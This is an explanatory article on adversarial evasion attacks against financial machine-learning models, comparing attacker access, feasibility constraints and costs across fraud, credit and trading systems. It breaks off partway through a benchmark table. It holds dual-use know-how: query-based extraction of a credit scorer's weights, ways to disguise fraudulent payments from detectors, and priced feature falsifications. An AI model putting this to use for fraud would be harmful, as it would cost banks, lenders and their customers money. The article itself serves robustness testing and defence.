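# Adversarial attacks on financial machine-learning models: single-step, optimisation-based and transfer attacks compared by access, cost and impact

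## What an adversarial attack on a financial model is

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change is called the perturbation, written δ, so an original record x becomes x + δ. Researchers first studied such attacks on spam filters and image classifiers. They matter to financial firms because a model's output often triggers the next step without human review. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists transaction blocking, credit approval and portfolio rebalancing among these automatic steps.

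### Three models and the decisions they trigger

A short-horizon trading model forecasts a price a few seconds ahead. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) built simple ones from the order book, an exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell a share at stated prices. Each snapshot of the book holds the ten highest buying prices and the ten lowest selling prices, with the number of shares at each. The researchers took a snapshot every hundredth of a second for a minute and reduced each one to a size-weighted average price. From these 6,000 numbers, the model predicted whether the price ten seconds later would be up, down or not significantly changed. Their models were right 34 to 37% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Profitable models in the field typically beat such baselines by only a few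 percentage points.

In a live system, execution rules turn the model's forecast into an order faster than any person could check it. An attacker can change the model's input directly by placing orders, since the exchange sends the same order book to everyone. Traders did this by hand long before anyone automated it. In spoofing, a trader places orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them before they execute. Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Goldblum and colleagues regard spoofing orders as naive, hand-crafted perturbations.

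A fraud detector takes in the record of one transaction, which includes the amount, the card type, the product, perhaps the merchant's location, and fields that the platform fills in itself. Each record in IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments, has 392 columns. The detector outputs a risk score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the transaction is fraudulent. The firm lets low-scoring transactions through and blocks risky ones or passes them to a human investigator. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) therefore count an attack as unnoticed only if it gets past both the model and any person who looks at the record.

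A credit scorer estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender uses the score to approve, refuse or price the loan. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) groups the usual inputs under demographics, financial history, employment and income, loan characteristics, and the state of the economy. Applicants supply some of these inputs themselves, and an attacker can manipulate those. A borrower can misstate income or the purpose of a loan but cannot edit a credit bureau's records.

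### Loss, gradient and threshold

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, θ, to make a loss function J(θ, x, y) small. The loss measures how badly the model's output for the input x fits the correct label y. An attacker leaves θ unchanged and adjusts x to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, shows how to adjust x because it gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases.

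An invented credit scorer with two features makes this concrete. Let x₁ be the loan amount requested and x₂ the stated income, both in standard deviations from the average applicant. The model's default score is

p = σ(x₁ − 2x₂ − 2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An applicant who will in fact default asks for a slightly large loan (x₁ = 0.5) on a slightly low income (x₂ = −0.2). The sum inside the brackets is −1.1 and the score is 0.25. Under the usual logarithmic loss, J = −ln p for a defaulter, which here is 1.39, and the gradient is (p − 1) × (1, −2) = (−0.75, 1.50). Overstating income raises the loss twice as fast as asking for less money does. Both moves bring the default score down.

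The lender refuses any applicant whose score is above the decision threshold. This applicant's unaltered application would be approved at a threshold of 0.50 but is refused at 0.20, which gives the applicant a reason to cheat. Thresholds well below 0.5 are normal where bad cases are rare, because a model trained on few of them gives nearly everyone a low score. Cartella and colleagues tuned theirs to 0.192 on the German Credit dataset, which contains 1,000 loan applications, 300 of them bad risks. On validation data, the lower threshold raised the share of risky applications caught from 38.1% to 95.2%, but the share of refusals that were correct fell from 66.6% to 42.6%.

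A tester who gets the threshold wrong can miss the weakness. Cartella and colleagues ran three attack algorithms from a standard software library. The algorithms assumed a threshold of 0.5 and stopped as soon as the score dropped below it, so none of the resulting applications got past the real threshold. Given the correct threshold, all three algorithms succeeded on every risky application the model had caught. In one case, changing a single field, the status of the applicant's checking account, lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127 and turned a refusal into an acceptance.

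### How large is a change?

Judging whether a perturbation is small requires a measure that can compare attacks on different features. The literature mostly uses norms, which reduce a perturbation to a single number. The L0 norm counts the features that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂²) for two features. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. A perturbation budget, written ε when it bounds a norm, is the limit on how much the attacker may change the input.

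Each perturbation in the table below lowers the invented applicant's score from 0.250 to 0.198, just enough for the loan.

| Change to (loan amount, income) | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, +0.15) | 1 | 0.150 | 0.15 |
| (−0.06, +0.12) | 2 | 0.134 | 0.12 |
| (−0.10, +0.10) | 2 | 0.141 | 0.10 |

The effect is the same in every row, but a different row is the smallest change under each norm. An attacker who wants to falsify as few fields as possible changes only income, while one working under an L∞ limit changes both fields equally. A claim that a model "withstands perturbations up to 0.1" therefore means little without the norm and the units. If one standard deviation of income were $40,000, the change to income in the top row would be $6,000.

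Under an L∞ limit, an attack can shift a linear model's weighted sum further when the record has more features. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that with n features and weights of average magnitude m, changing each feature by at most ε can shift the sum by up to εmn. For the invented scorer, that is 0.1 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.3, the shift in the bottom row. With 100 features of the same average weight, it would be 15, with no feature changed by more than before. Real applicants cannot change most of the features, so 15 is an upper limit.

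L2 and L∞ limits were not designed for loan files. An L2 limit can allow one very large change to a field that an investigator always reads, while an L∞ limit favours small edits to many fields, each of which someone would have to falsify. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, L∞ attacks tended to be more effective and L2 attacks harder to notice.

### Attacks at decision time, and what the attacker wants

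The attacks described so far target a model that has already been trained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls them evasion and distinguishes them from poisoning, where the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the model learns the wrong rule. A loan applicant who overstates income is attempting evasion, while someone who slips mislabelled loans into the lender's historical records is poisoning the next model trained on them. Evasion and poisoning need different tests, and the single-step, optimisation-based and transfer attacks compared here are all evasion. The two can overlap in practice, because fraud teams retrain on recent transactions and a successful fraud that nobody reports may enter the next training set labelled as legitimate.

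Attackers also differ in which error they want. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. With two classes the distinction nearly disappears, since the only wrong answer for a fraudulent payment is "legitimate". The direction of the error still matters, because a test that counts every changed decision will include honest customers flagged as suspects, which is not an outcome fraudsters want.

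Changing a three-class trading model's prediction from "up" to "no significant change" may only leave a trading program idle, while changing it to "down" may make the program sell. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes a targeted universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that pushes the model towards a chosen output on many different inputs, including market data the attacker has not yet seen.

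### From images to financial records

Evasion is older than deep learning, and Vassilev and colleagues point to work from 2004 on spam filters that used linear models. In 2013 two groups independently found that an attacker could use a model's own gradients to search for a damaging change. One group, Christian Szegedy and co-authors, studied neural networks that classify images. They looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". The changes could be too slight for a person to see. The same altered image also often fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, which is the basis of transfer attacks.

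The other group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, online version), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, studied the detection of malicious PDF files, a problem closer to fraud. Their detectors gave each file a continuous score and compared it with a threshold. The attack lowered the score as far as possible while keeping the altered file within a fixed distance of the original. They did this rather than stop just below the threshold because a defender could catch a file that barely passed by adjusting the threshold slightly, as with the invented applicant at 0.198.

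A year later Goodfellow and colleagues showed that an attack can need very little computation. Using one gradient calculation per image, they raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. The result also showed that deep networks are not the only vulnerable models, which matters for lenders because many still use logistic regression.

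The move to finance came at the end of the decade. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) considered a bank customer who falsifies a loan application, and attacked neural networks trained on four credit datasets. They pointed out that features, unlike pixels, are not interchangeable. A loan officer will examine income much more closely than the number of pets, so their attack preferred fields of low apparent importance. It changed the decision for about 95% of test records on three of the datasets and 86% on the fourth. However, the experiment made the attack easier by treating whole-number fields as continuous and dropping categories that have no natural order, so some of the altered applications could not have existed. Later work addressed this weakness. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) credits one group with weighing the cost and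 benefit of changing each feature, and another with requiring related fields to stay consistent.

Financial data also differ from images in the rarity of bad cases, such as fraud or loan default. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit models, uses four public datasets in which bad cases make up 0.17%, 0.6%, 3.5% and, for loan defaults, 20% of the data. On the first dataset, a model that passed every transaction would be 99.83% accurate and catch no fraud. Accuracy under attack is about as uninformative, so the benchmark relies mainly on PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks rare bad cases above good ones.

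The type of model also matters, because attacks that follow gradients don't work directly on boosted trees such as XGBoost, which remain a common choice for fraud detection. These models add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a chain of splits such as "amount above $200". The score stays flat as the amount rises, then jumps when the amount passes a split, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show an attacker how to change the input. This does not in itself protect the model. Cartella and colleagues attacked an XGBoost model in the German Credit experiments. They also built altered transactions on a substitute model and submitted 44 of them to a fraud system in live use. The system gave 35 a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 without a human check. The sample is small and the company disclosed nothing else about the system, but few published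 attacks on financial models have been tested on a production system.

### Families of attack and the order of a test

A single-step attack computes one gradient and uses it to change the input once. An optimisation-based attack searches over many steps for the most damaging perturbation, or for the smallest one that works. Both usually assume white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. A transfer attack builds the perturbation on another model, often a surrogate the attacker has trained to stand in for the target, and then uses it on the target itself. Another black-box method is to query the target with chosen inputs and work only from the scores or decisions it returns.

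In a robustness test, each choice limits the next. The tester first settles the attacker's access, which determines which attacks are possible, and then works out which changes would leave a feasible record, one that could exist in reality. The tester then runs the attacks, compares the resources each one used, and measures the damage in terms that suit the task, such as missed fraud or trading losses. Finally, the tester strengthens the model and attacks it again, with attacks redesigned around the new defence. Skipping that redesign has misled researchers. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that broke 13 published defences by adapting the attack to each.

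## Deciding what the attacker knows and can observe

A tester should write down the attacker's access before choosing an attack. The labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" are too loose for this. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compares how published papers use them. One paper defines a white-box attacker as having the model but not its training data, while another uses "grey-box" for an attacker who has almost everything except the training data.

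Listing each item separately avoids the problem. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, describe a fraudster's knowledge with five items:

Θ = (D, X, f, w, H)

The attacker has full, partial or no knowledge of each of five things: the training data (D), the features and how the bank computes them (X), the learning algorithm (f), the trained parameters (w) and the victim's past payments (H). H is included because a fraud detector compares a payment with the customer's past spending, such as the total for the past week. A fraudster who doesn't know that total can't work out the model's input.

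The list leaves out answers from the live model because these fraudsters prepare their payments without querying it. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) cover these answers in *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks on image classifiers. They ask how detailed the answers are, whether the attacker can choose each query after seeing the previous answer, and how much other useful data the attacker holds.

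### From full access to no answers

| What the attacker has | Usual label | Attacks this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | White-box | Single-step and optimisation-based attacks on the model itself |
| Features and some training data | Grey-box | Transfer attacks from a surrogate model |
| Scores for chosen inputs | Black-box | Query-based attacks that follow changes in the score |
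| Decisions for chosen inputs | Black-box | Query-based attacks that look for the point where the decision flips |
| No answers | Black-box | Transfer attacks from a surrogate trained on outside data, or blind changes |

An attacker may fit more than one of these rows. A fraudster may know the features and also see decisions, and anyone with a copy of the model can score unlimited inputs in private. For boosted trees, that private copy is the main benefit of white-box access because the gradients are useless. FraudBench, by Zeng and colleagues, therefore evaluates its XGBoost models mainly with black-box attacks.

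An attacker who sees scores can learn much more than one who sees only decisions. Suppose a lender's website used the invented credit scorer, p = σ(x₁ − 2x₂ − 2), and returned the exact score for any loan amount and income. An attacker who guessed that the model was a logistic regression could submit (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and would receive 0.119, 0.269 and 0.018. The formula ln(p/(1 − p)) turns these scores back into weighted sums of about −2, −1 and −4. The constant is therefore −2 and the weights are 1 and −2, so three queries are enough to give a black-box attacker white-box knowledge of the model. Rounding the scores to whole percentages would barely protect the model, since the attacker would still estimate the weights at 1.00 and −1.90. If the website returned only "approved" or "refused", each answer would show only which side of the threshold the application fell on.

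### What a trader, a fraudster and a borrower can see

A trader sees the same order book as everyone else but can't see a rival's model, and often can't tell whether a rival is using one. The rival's orders arrive mixed with everyone else's, so the trader can't clearly see when the model's forecast changes. But the trader has plenty of public market data for training a surrogate, so a transfer attack with no queries is the natural starting point.

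A card fraudster, by contrast, can see whether a payment goes through, but has little data to train on and may lose the card after one refusal. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) assumes an attacker who can submit any valid input and see the resulting label, but who tries to use few queries because repeated attempts cost money and attract attention. With stolen cards, the attacker may get only a handful of attempts per card.

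The system's response is also hard for an attacker to interpret. A bank can decline a payment because the account is empty or because a fixed rule applies, and in either case the attacker learns nothing about the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. The final output depends on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer caught a message.

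A loan applicant sees a decision and perhaps the reasons for a refusal. A reason such as "income too low for the amount requested" reveals two features and the direction to change each. If the lender prices loans by risk, the interest rate offered works as a coarse score. Applying repeatedly under one name leaves a record, but an online tool that quotes a rate before a formal application could let an attacker collect many answers with little risk of detection. A tester should therefore review every letter, quote and error message that reaches an applicant.

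### How access widens

These starting points assume that the firm keeps its model and data secret. An insider can break that assumption, and Carminati and colleagues justify their white-box case with an intern who has collected everything about the bank's detector. Their weaker attacker holds an old leaked dataset, or one from another bank. Attackers can also use malware on a customer's device to collect the payment history needed to compute the features. The researchers assume one month of history, about 18 payments for a typical active customer in their data.

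Shared vendors give attackers another route to a model. If two lenders buy the same scoring model, an attacker can test applications at the less watchful lender and use the results at the other. Open-weight components, whose parameters anyone can download, also widen access. A lender might use an open-weight model to read payslips and pass the extracted income to a private scorer. The attacker can then compute gradients for the payslip reader but not for the scorer, so the access statement should treat the two separately.

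An attacker's knowledge can also go out of date. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that researchers developed most attacks against static systems, while many real applications process a continuous stream of data. If a bank retrains its model every two weeks, a stolen copy matches the current version less closely each time. Knowledge of the features and the vendor usually lasts longer because these change more slowly.

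A threat model should list what an attacker can do separately from what the attacker knows. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) lists query access and control over the training set, the model and the source code as capabilities. For example, an employee who can read the model file but cannot alter stored payments still has to commit fraud through the payment form.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

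If real fraudsters never use gradients, a white-box test may waste money that a bank could spend on ordinary fraud controls. Apruzzese and colleagues make the best-known case for this view. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computation. They also obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks that have been known for decades.

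They attribute the pattern to cost, since criminals choose the cheapest method that works. Their poster quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of the AI team at the security company Sophos, who argued that the expense lies in building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable mark, not in computing an adversarial example.

However, the phishing sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss a well-optimised attack, which would aim for a confident wrong answer. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients, and say only that they cannot yet prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient use and argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes that need neither knowledge nor queries.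 It cites Apruzzese for the lack of evidence and adds no new search for incidents.

Supporters of white-box testing start from Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) applies the principle to classifiers and assumes that attackers know the details of the detector. The analogy is imperfect, because a cipher with a public design still has a secret key and a fraud model has no equivalent. Even so, a bank that relies on secrecy has no protection left once an employee copies the model file, and it may never learn about it.

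*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the "no gradients" argument more directly. An attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep whichever worked best, which the paper treats as much the same attack as its own, with random choice in place of the gradient. On this view, gradients speed up the search for weaknesses that a patient attacker could find anyway. This reasoning holds where the attacker gets many answers from the model or has a good surrogate, but it is much weaker for a fraudster who loses a card each time a transaction is refused.

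A white-box test estimates how bad an attack could be, while a test with realistic access estimates what the bank is likely to face. If a model survives a strong white-box test, there is little need to debate what an attacker would know, but failing one does not show that criminals can exploit the weakness today. Few financial models are likely to survive, so most testers will need both results and should report them separately.

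### Evasion outside the laboratory

There is little published evidence about real attacks on financial models. Traders have misled trading programs by spoofing, sometimes with automated orders, but spoofing does not require an attack computed against a particular model. For fraud detection, the work closest to practice comes from researchers measuring weaknesses. Cartella and colleagues tested their attacks on a live system. Earlier, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, built a tool that disguises frauds as a customer's normal behaviour and tested it on data from one of Italy's largest banks.

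*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) finds this pattern more widely. It reviews supposed real-world cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some were demonstrations by academics without malicious intent, and others would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted.

Some well-known AI frauds deceived people without evading a model. The Philadelphia Fed's *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise* describes criminals who used a synthetic voice to persuade a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates to approve a $35 million transfer. The case therefore doesn't show how a fraud detector would perform.

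The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. When a fraudulent payment gets through, the bank records the amount and the time but not how the fraudster chose them, so a lucky guess and an optimised attack can leave identical records. Banks also have little reason to publish their failures, and a general incident database would probably miss most of them.

### What extra knowledge was worth to a fraudster

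Two projects at the Politecnico di Milano measured how much a fraudster gains from knowing more. Carminati and colleagues used two sets of genuine payments from one banking group, about 549,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. They added synthetic frauds, designed with bank experts, to make up about 1% of the data. They trained five detectors on the later set and tested them alongside Banksealer, a system the bank already used. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of payments, roughly what bank staff could inspect.

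The simulated attacker controlled only the amount and time of a payment. The attacker ran each candidate payment through a surrogate model and submitted only those the model classified as legitimate. The table gives results for the plan with the largest payments, five of €15,000 from each of 320 victims. The first figure is the evasion rate (the share of submitted frauds that the detector missed), and the second is the money stolen, in millions of euros.

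| Detector | Older data only (black-box) | Bank's training data | Feature list (grey-box) | Everything (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 62%, 8.1 | 59%, 6.3 | 65%, 8.3 | 100%, 7.7 |
| Neural network | 88%, 14.0 | 87%, 11.6 | 93%, 14.6 | 100%, 18.2 |
| XGBoost | 87%, 13.4 | 83%, 10.5 | 93%, 14.1 | 100%, 17.6 |
| Logistic regression | 98%, 16.2 | 98%, 13.8 | 100%, 16.4 | 100%, 23.2 |
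| Active learning | 84%, 11.8 | 78%, 8.7 | 90%, 11.8 | 100%, 6.6 |
| Banksealer | 75%, 11.7 | 75%, 9.5 | not tested | 100%, 5.3 |

Partial knowledge gained the attacker little. Even the bank's own training data did not help, and the choice of detector mattered more than anything short of full access. (The paper's abstract puts evasion at 60% to 100%, but in one of the other plans the active-learning detector, which learns from analysts' feedback, kept it down to 45%.)

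The 100% in the white-box column was almost guaranteed, because the attacker screened payments with a copy of the detector and tuned the screening until nothing was caught. Against the random forest, this caution meant that the white-box attacker submitted 32% of the planned frauds, compared with 70% for the black-box attacker, and stole slightly less despite knowing everything. A white-box test gives an upper limit on losses only if the simulated attacker tries to maximise them.

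An evasion rate also means little without the miss rate before the attack. On validation data, the random forest caught 96% of the synthetic frauds, so its 62% evasion rate is a serious failure. Banksealer caught only 11.5% with the settings the bank's analysts had left in place, so its 75% evasion rate is no evidence that the attack worked.

The black-box attack was also risky for the criminal, because the random forest detected between 68% and 93% of the attacks on individual victims across the three plans. Both datasets came from the same bank, so the experiment doesn't test how well a surrogate trained on another bank's customers would do.

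*AdvBench* (Biarese, 2023), a master's thesis, extended this work to nine attacks and five detectors over eight simulated weeks. Each detector was retrained every two weeks, with the frauds it had missed labelled as legitimate payments, so the totals combine the effects of evasion and poisoning. Under the most cautious of three attack strategies, the best of the nine attacks stole €3.0 million from the random forest with black-box access, €3.2 million with grey-box access and €3.8 million with white-box access. Against the neural network, the figures were €0.21 million, €0.34 million and €2.6 million. Compared with black-box access, white-box access increased the amount stolen by about a quarter against the random forest and more than twelvefold against the neural network.

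Access mattered most for attacks that use gradients. With the neural network as the detector, the single-step attack stole €29,000 with black-box access, €258,000 with grey-box access and €2.2 million with white-box access. With black-box access, all four gradient attacks stole less, for every detector and strategy, than a simple search that adjusts the amount and timing of payments until the surrogate accepts them. Against logistic regression, under the cautious strategy, the search stole sixty times as much as the single-step attack, so a black-box test that used only the single-step attack would have made that detector look far safer than it was.

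This supports the view that real attackers have little need for gradients, but the comparison was uneven. The gradient attacks had to use a neural network as their surrogate, and it rejected many more legitimate payments than the XGBoost surrogate used in the other attacks. The neural network let far fewer payments through, though those usually evaded the tree-based detectors.

### An access statement for a card-fraud model

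The statement below describes a realistic attacker and a worst-case attacker for an invented card issuer whose detector is an XGBoost model, and gives the reason for assuming each. The numbers are examples that a real issuer would replace with figures from its own fraud cases.

| Item | Realistic attacker | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A group with 500 stolen card numbers | The same group, helped by an employee |
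| Goal | Steal as much as possible, accepting that some cards will be blocked | The same |
| Parameters | None | A full copy of the current model and its threshold |
| Features | Guesses amount, time, merchant type and country | The full list and how the issuer computes each one |
| Training data | Public fraud datasets only | The issuer's last six months of payments |
| Victim's history | None | One month for each card |
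| Answers from the live system | Accepted or declined, with no score and no reason | The same, plus unlimited scores from the private copy |
| Live attempts | Two per card, so at most 1,000 | The same |
| Can change | Amount, time and choice of merchant | The same, since the employee cannot edit stored records |
| Attacks to run | Blind changes, transfer from a surrogate, and decision-only queries spread across cards | Score-based search on the copy, and transfer from a neural surrogate trained on the issuer's data |
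| Reason for the assumption | Past fraud cases and a review of every message the payment page returns | Eleven employees and one vendor can download the model file |
| Review when | The decline messages or the limit on attempts change | The issuer retrains the model or changes who can download it |

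## Deciding which changes to a record are possible

An access statement lists the fields an attacker can change. The tester must also work out which values those fields can take, which other fields must change with them, and what each change would cost the attacker. A norm bound limits the size of a change but provides none of this information. It suits images because a picture with slightly different pixel values is still a picture, whereas slightly changing the numbers in a loan application may produce one that no borrower could submit.

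In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. They then applied projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient in many small steps, to 4,000 bad-risk loans. PGD changed the network's decision on 22.2% of them, but none of the altered records was feasible.

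The size of a change under a norm also doesn't show how hard the change is to make. Models usually receive a category such as device type in one-hot form, with a 1 in the column for the actual value and a 0 in the column for each other possible value. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone changes two columns by 1 each, so the switch has an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 size of 1.41. An L∞ budget of 0.1 rules it out, even though a fraudster can fake the device with cheap software. The same budget allows a change to an applicant's age, which the lender can check against an identity document.

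Even specialists in tabular data can overlook whether a change is possible. *TabAttackBench* opens with a German Credit record and an altered version that it describes as realistic. The alteration lengthens the loan from 24 months to 31.3 and lowers the borrower's age from 64 to 58.6. It also turns a predicted repayment into a predicted default, the opposite of what a borrower would want.

### Four kinds of rule

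| Rule | Example from a loan application | How an attack can obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The amount lies between the lender's minimum and maximum | Move an outlying value back to the nearest limit |
| Category | The loan has exactly one stated purpose | Restore a single permitted value |
| Arithmetic | Open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts | Recompute one field from the others, or penalise the violation |
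| Mutability | The borrower cannot edit a credit bureau's records | Leave the field as it was |

For Lending Club, Simonetto and colleagues set 94 range limits, which are the lowest and highest training values for each of 47 columns. They also wrote ten arithmetic rules, seven of them non-linear, and listed 19 fields that the borrower cannot change because the lender controls them.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes each rule as an inequality, gⱼ(x) ≤ bⱼ, and looks for the smallest perturbation, by L2 norm, that changes the decision without violating any inequality. The account rule becomes "open accounts − total accounts ≤ 0", and an equation becomes a pair of inequalities. Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty, which is zero when the record obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. Subtracting the penalties from the loss steers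 a gradient attack towards feasible records.

The tester writes the mutability rules as a mask m, a list with a 1 for each column the attacker can change and a 0 for every other column. Multiplying every step of the attack by m, column by column, leaves the fixed columns unchanged. If the columns are loan amount, stated income and credit-bureau score, with m = (1, 1, 0), a step of (−0.02, 0.03, 0.05) becomes (−0.02, 0.03, 0). The safest approach is to decide mutability for each original field and copy its value to every column derived from it. All the one-hot columns for loan purpose, for example, then get the same value.

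### The loan instalment

On a standard loan, the monthly instalment follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, (1.01)³⁶ is 1.4308, so the monthly payment is 10,000 × 0.033214, or 332.14.

If an attack cuts the loan to 9,500 and changes nothing else, the formula gives an instalment of 315.54, but the record still shows 332.14. Any system that recomputes the instalment will find the discrepancy of 16.60 and can reject the application before the model scores it.

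Overwriting the instalment with 315.54 repairs the record. Raising the interest rate to about 1.30% a month would also satisfy the formula, but the lender sets the rate. An arithmetic rule should therefore specify which field to recalculate.

The timing of the repair also matters. Simonetto and colleagues let PGD finish, then used a mathematical solver to look for a feasible record close to each result. The solver found one for 2.4% of the loans, and none of these still fooled the network. When they built penalties and repairs into the attack itself, 9.9% of the loans yielded a feasible record that fooled the network. A slower evolutionary search raised this to 97.5%.

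*Constrained Adaptive Attack* found a similar effect with CAPGD, a later gradient attack that repairs the record at every step so that it satisfies equations such as the instalment formula. On Lending Club data, CAPGD cut the accuracy of TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, from 67.4% to 6.3%, but only to 30.4% without the repairs. The repairs made no clear difference on datasets of phishing links and hospital patients, so a tester can't assume that every dataset needs them.

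### Repairing a card type

Suppose a fraud detector encodes the card network in three columns (Visa, Mastercard and American Express), so a Visa payment is (1, 0, 0). A gradient attack on that payment treats the columns as ordinary numbers and might change them to (0.45, 0.55, 0.10), values that no real card could have. One-hot repair sets the largest value to 1 and the others to 0, which gives (0, 1, 0), an ordinary Mastercard payment.

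The repair can also cancel the change. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attack can move (1, 0, 0) no further than (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which the repair turns back into (1, 0, 0). The same happens under any budget below 0.5. To find out whether switching cards fools the model, a tester has to exempt categories from the norm or try each permitted value.

### Budgets stated in money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the norm with the attacker's expenses. An altered record x′ is within budget if the total cost of the changes, c(x, x′), is no more than a fixed sum. Because some successful attacks bring in far more than others, they also define the attacker's utility as the gain from the record minus its cost:

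u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

In this version, the attacker uses a record only if its utility reaches a chosen margin, τ, so the attacker will spend more when the potential gain is larger.

For the IEEE-CIS payments, they priced three changes: $0.10 for the device type, $0.20 for the email domain, and $20 for a different type of payment card, based on darknet prices at the time. All three together cost $20.30. A fraudster who wants at least $50 in profit would pay that to push through a $200 payment but not a $60 one.

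Most of the attack's success came from cheap changes. With a budget of $10, too little to buy a card, the attack succeeded on 45% of the transactions that the models had originally classified correctly, averaged over three types of model. A budget of $30 raised the rate only to 57%.

For Home Credit, a dataset of loan applications, the prices run from $0.10 for the hour of the application to $1,000 for a fake diploma. Temporarily transferring a car to another owner costs $100. Prices need not rise in proportion to the change. In credit piggybacking, a borrower pays someone with a good credit record to share an account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves the borrower's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, and in general

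c = $10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

where x and x′ are the scores before and after.

These prices are rough, and some will be wrong for a particular lender. For example, an extra dollar of income is priced at a dollar, but a borrower who types a false income into an unchecked form pays nothing. Attackers can also spread the cost of a phone number over several applications. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, so it is safer to guess low.

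Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, and their successful Home Credit attacks earn an average of $400,000 to $600,000. A borrower who intends to repay gains far less. For simplicity, the researchers avoided fields that depend on one another, so their attack did not have to satisfy constraints like the instalment rule.

### FraudBench: the same attack under four protocols

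FraudBench tests how much the result changes with the way these rules are handled. Zeng and colleagues built on earlier work such as *TabularBench*, a general benchmark for deep-learning models on tabular data. Their four datasets are IEEE-CIS, Lending Club, real card payments (CCFD) and simulated card payments (Sparkov). They sampled a tenth of the records from each dataset and kept a fifth of that sample for testing.

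The target was a small neural network, and the researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The attack was CAPGD, with ten steps and an L∞ budget of ε = 0.1. Numerical columns were in standard deviations, so each could move by a tenth of one. They ran the attack under four protocols:

- Unconstrained: the attack ignores the rules.
- Filtered afterwards: the researchers take the unconstrained results and discard every infeasible record.
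- Projected: after each step, the program recomputes the instalment (Lending Club) or repairs the one-hot columns (IEEE-CIS and Sparkov).
- Projected with a mask: the program also applies a mutability mask to each step.

The table gives the PR-AUC under attack, then the average number of feasible flips, which are records that changed the model's prediction and obeyed every rule on the list.

| Dataset | PR-AUC before attack | Unconstrained | Filtered | Projected | Projected with mask |
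|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105; 3.7 | 0.306; 3.7 | 0.105; 2,071.0 | 0.105; 2,832.3 |
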